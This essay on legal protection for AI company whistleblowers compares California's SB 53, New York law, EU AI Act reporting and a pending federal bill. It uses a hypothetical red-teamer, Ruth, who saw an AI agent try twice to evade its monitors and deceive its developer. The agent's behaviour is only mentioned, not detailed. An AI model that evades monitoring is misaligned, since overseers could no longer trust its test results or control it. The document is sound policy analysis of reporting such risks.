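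Ruth needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so she can be wrong and still be protected. The company would cite the agent's clean test results to argue that her belief was unreasonable. Her best response would be specific evidence, such as the dates of the two attempts, the agent's settings and what the monitors recorded. A general feeling that the agent was untrustworthy would probably not be enough.

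The law, as FindLaw reproduces it, protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Institute for Law & AI notes that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress and that the law does not explicitly protect going public, even in an emergency. An employee who relied on this law alone would therefore take a risk by publishing a resignation essay or posting on X.

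Outside safety researchers are not on the list either, so a warning to METR, for example, would not by itself qualify under this rule.

Large developers must give covered employees a reasonable internal way to report such dangers anonymously. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and their response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. Jones complained that Microsoft gave him no tracking number, and monthly updates would deal with that kind of problem.

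The law does not define "reasonable", so a company could have its own lawyers run the channel, although they work for the company and not for Ruth. It also doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to find out who sent a report. If only five people red-teamed the agent, a detailed account of its behaviour would practically identify Ruth.

The standard for being protected is also stricter than the standard for using the channel. Ruth may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation covers her only if she has reasonable cause to believe it. If she reported only a hunch and the company identified and dismissed her, she might have no claim under this rule, even though she had used the channel properly. The stricter standard may discourage some useful early warnings.

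### When the company has broken a law

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reasonably believes that an employer has broken the law and reports it to the government or to someone in the company who can deal with it. SB 53 makes this older protection more useful by adding legal duties whose violation employees can report. Large developers must follow their published safety frameworks and not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

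The behaviour Ruth saw is probably not a critical safety incident. Deceiving the developer to get around monitoring can count as one, but not during an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour, which is the kind red-teamers run. If the agent did the same thing during ordinary work, and this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company would have to report it. An employee who believed the company had failed to report it could then complain about a breach of the law, whatever her job.

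Ruth's position would also improve if the company announced that the agent had never tried to evade its monitors. She could then report the statement as false without having to show that more than 50 people were in danger. But the company would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, for example because nobody had told its author about her results.

### Proving retaliation

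To prove retaliation under SB 53, Ruth would first have to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court could order the company to pay her legal fees. It could also temporarily block the retaliation, and in deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak.

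This burden of proof helps because companies usually give another reason for dismissing an employee who has raised concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53's burden of proof might not have helped her, because concerns about child safety would not usually amount to a catastrophic risk.

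The fine for retaliation is unlikely to deter a large developer. The state can impose up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer. A lawsuit could cost the company much more, but the employee would have to bring it.

### New York and the European Union

If Ruth worked in New York, she would not need to predict a catastrophe to be protected. The state's general whistleblower law covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even when no law has been broken, and the Institute for Law & AI says that significant harm to one person can be enough. The law could therefore cover warnings about both the chatbot that encourages suicidal users and the hospitals. According to Sayidali and colleagues, New York is the exception, since most states protect only people who report violations of the law.

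The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of European law, and this protection was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Ruth's report would not be protected if she accepted that the company had broken no rule. But the Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If she reasonably believed that the company's tests were too weak to meet that duty, she could report a suspected breach even though the agent had passed them all.

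The European AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among the tool's intended users. They can write in any official EU language and remain anonymous. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. That would help with a concern like Ruth's, since an official would almost certainly need to ask what the agent did.

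The Commission opened the tool about eight months before the legal protection was due to begin. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, the Commission acknowledged this gap, which left early users exposed to retaliation. European rules may also do little to protect an employee in San Francisco who works under an American contract. Many of the Act's duties might not apply to a model, such as OpenAI's prototype, that the company never put on the European market.

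### The federal bill

No federal law in force specifically protects AI company employees who report dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Institute for Law & AI traces the bill partly to the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements. In 2024, whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI says it has corrected the agreements, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

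The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect someone who reports a violation of federal law involving AI, or a security weakness that could let an outsider steal advanced AI technology. It would also cover reports of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The employee could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or people in the company with authority to act. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, and a reasonable belief that one of these problems exists would be enough.

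The wording could still leave Ruth exposed, because it protects her for reporting a failure to respond to a danger but may not protect her for reporting the danger itself. If her manager fired her the day after she told him about a danger, the company could argue that there had been nothing to respond to when she spoke to him, and so no failure to report. A court might well reject that argument, but Congress could prevent it by explicitly protecting employees who report the danger itself.

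Under the bill, an employee who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. She would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could usually go to court if it had not decided within 180 days. Her employment contract could not force her into private arbitration. The bill offers no financial reward for reporting, unlike the law on fraud against the government.

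The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley had tried in late September to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress was still working on that bill in mid-November, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

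A draft package, the Great American AI Act, could also weaken the state laws. For three years, it would override state rules on how companies build AI models. The office of one of its two authors said that it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear whether the override would cover SB 53's ban on retaliation, which is part of California's employment law. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, but its authors have already split it into 11 bills, which Congress could pass separately.

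### What changes for a contractor

AI companies often hire contractors for red teaming and safety evaluations, so Ruth could easily have done the same work as a contractor. In California, she would then lose her protection. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of contractors among the changes to SB 53 before it became law. A contractor who worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that she was an employee, but she would have to raise the alarm before knowing whether the court would agree. Outside organisations that evaluate models get no protection either.

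| Rule | Ruth as an employee | Ruth as a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's rule on catastrophic risks | Protected if she reasonably believes the danger meets the threshold | Not protected, unless a court treats her as an employee |
| California's general law | Protected only if she reasonably believes a law was broken | Not protected, with the same possible exception |
| New York's general law | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected on the same terms |
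| EU rules | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act and European rules cover her job | Protected on the same terms |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Would be protected if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond to the danger | Would be protected on the same terms |

Sayidali and colleagues say the defence-bill amendment added contractors, but Grassley's original bill already included current and former independent contractors. California's exclusion of contractors is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a contractor who sees the agent hide from its monitors has the same evidence as an employee would and is usually easier to dismiss.

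### Whether the channels work

The best-known study of internal reporting systems is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. It draws on records of more than a million reports by employees of American public companies, obtained from NAVEX Global, a large hotline provider. Companies whose staff used the systems more tended to face fewer lawsuits later and to pay less in settlements. Heavy use may therefore be a good sign, because it can mean that staff trust the hotline and that managers hear of problems while they are still small.

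The study cannot show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. A well-managed company may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. All the companies were customers of one provider, which benefits commercially from evidence that hotlines work. Employees mostly use hotlines for matters such as harassment, theft or false accounts, which a trained investigator can usually settle by interviewing people and reading documents. To settle Ruth's concern, an investigator would have to understand the agent and probably run new tests. A dangerous model may produce no lawsuits until it has done serious harm, so a lack of lawsuits would be weak evidence that an AI company's hotline was working.

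Reporting to the government has a similar weakness. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The state's emergency services office receives the companies' incident reports but has no clear power to make the companies change anything. If Ruth called the attorney general, the law would protect her, but it might not give anyone the power to stop the launch. The institute wants both state offices to have access to specialists who can judge such reports, which would at least help the offices ask the right questions.

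### Trade secrets, leaks and misuse

Companies have good reason to worry about what employees disclose, because a report about a dangerous model may reveal training methods that competitors want. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that legislators must weigh this concern against protecting employees, and argues that the federal bill does so better than SB 53 while covering more people and more kinds of disclosure. Both measures mainly protect reports made inside the company or to public authorities, so neither gives employees a general right to share secrets with a newspaper. The federal bill also protects only lawful acts, so it would not excuse breaking into an executive's email to find evidence.

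Leaks that help an attacker are more dangerous than leaks of trade secrets. If Ruth had found a way to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a model, a full copy of her evidence would contain those instructions. She could usually explain the danger without them by describing the kind of request and how often it worked. An authorised expert could then see the rest under controlled conditions. The authorities also need secure ways to receive such reports. SB 53 sets no confidentiality requirements for reports to the attorney general, which is bad for the employee and for the security of what she sends. The European tool's secure inbox is a better approach.

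Some employees may also misuse the protection. Someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a safety concern first and then claim retaliation. SB 53 allows companies to discipline employees for unrelated conduct, but a company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway, so some of these claims will succeed. If a judge thinks it 65% likely that a company would have dismissed an employee anyway, the company would win under a more-likely-than-not standard but would probably lose under this one. The stricter standard still seems acceptable, since the company has the personnel files and the employee usually doesn't.

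Protected employees will raise false alarms, which take time to investigate. Limiting protection to alarms that prove correct would avoid some of this work, but would also silence many people who are right. In the earlier invented example, a tester who flagged a launch that had passed its tests would have an 86% chance of being unprotected, and would sensibly keep quiet. Requiring a reasonable belief is a better compromise, as long as courts do not treat clean test results as proof that the belief was unreasonable.
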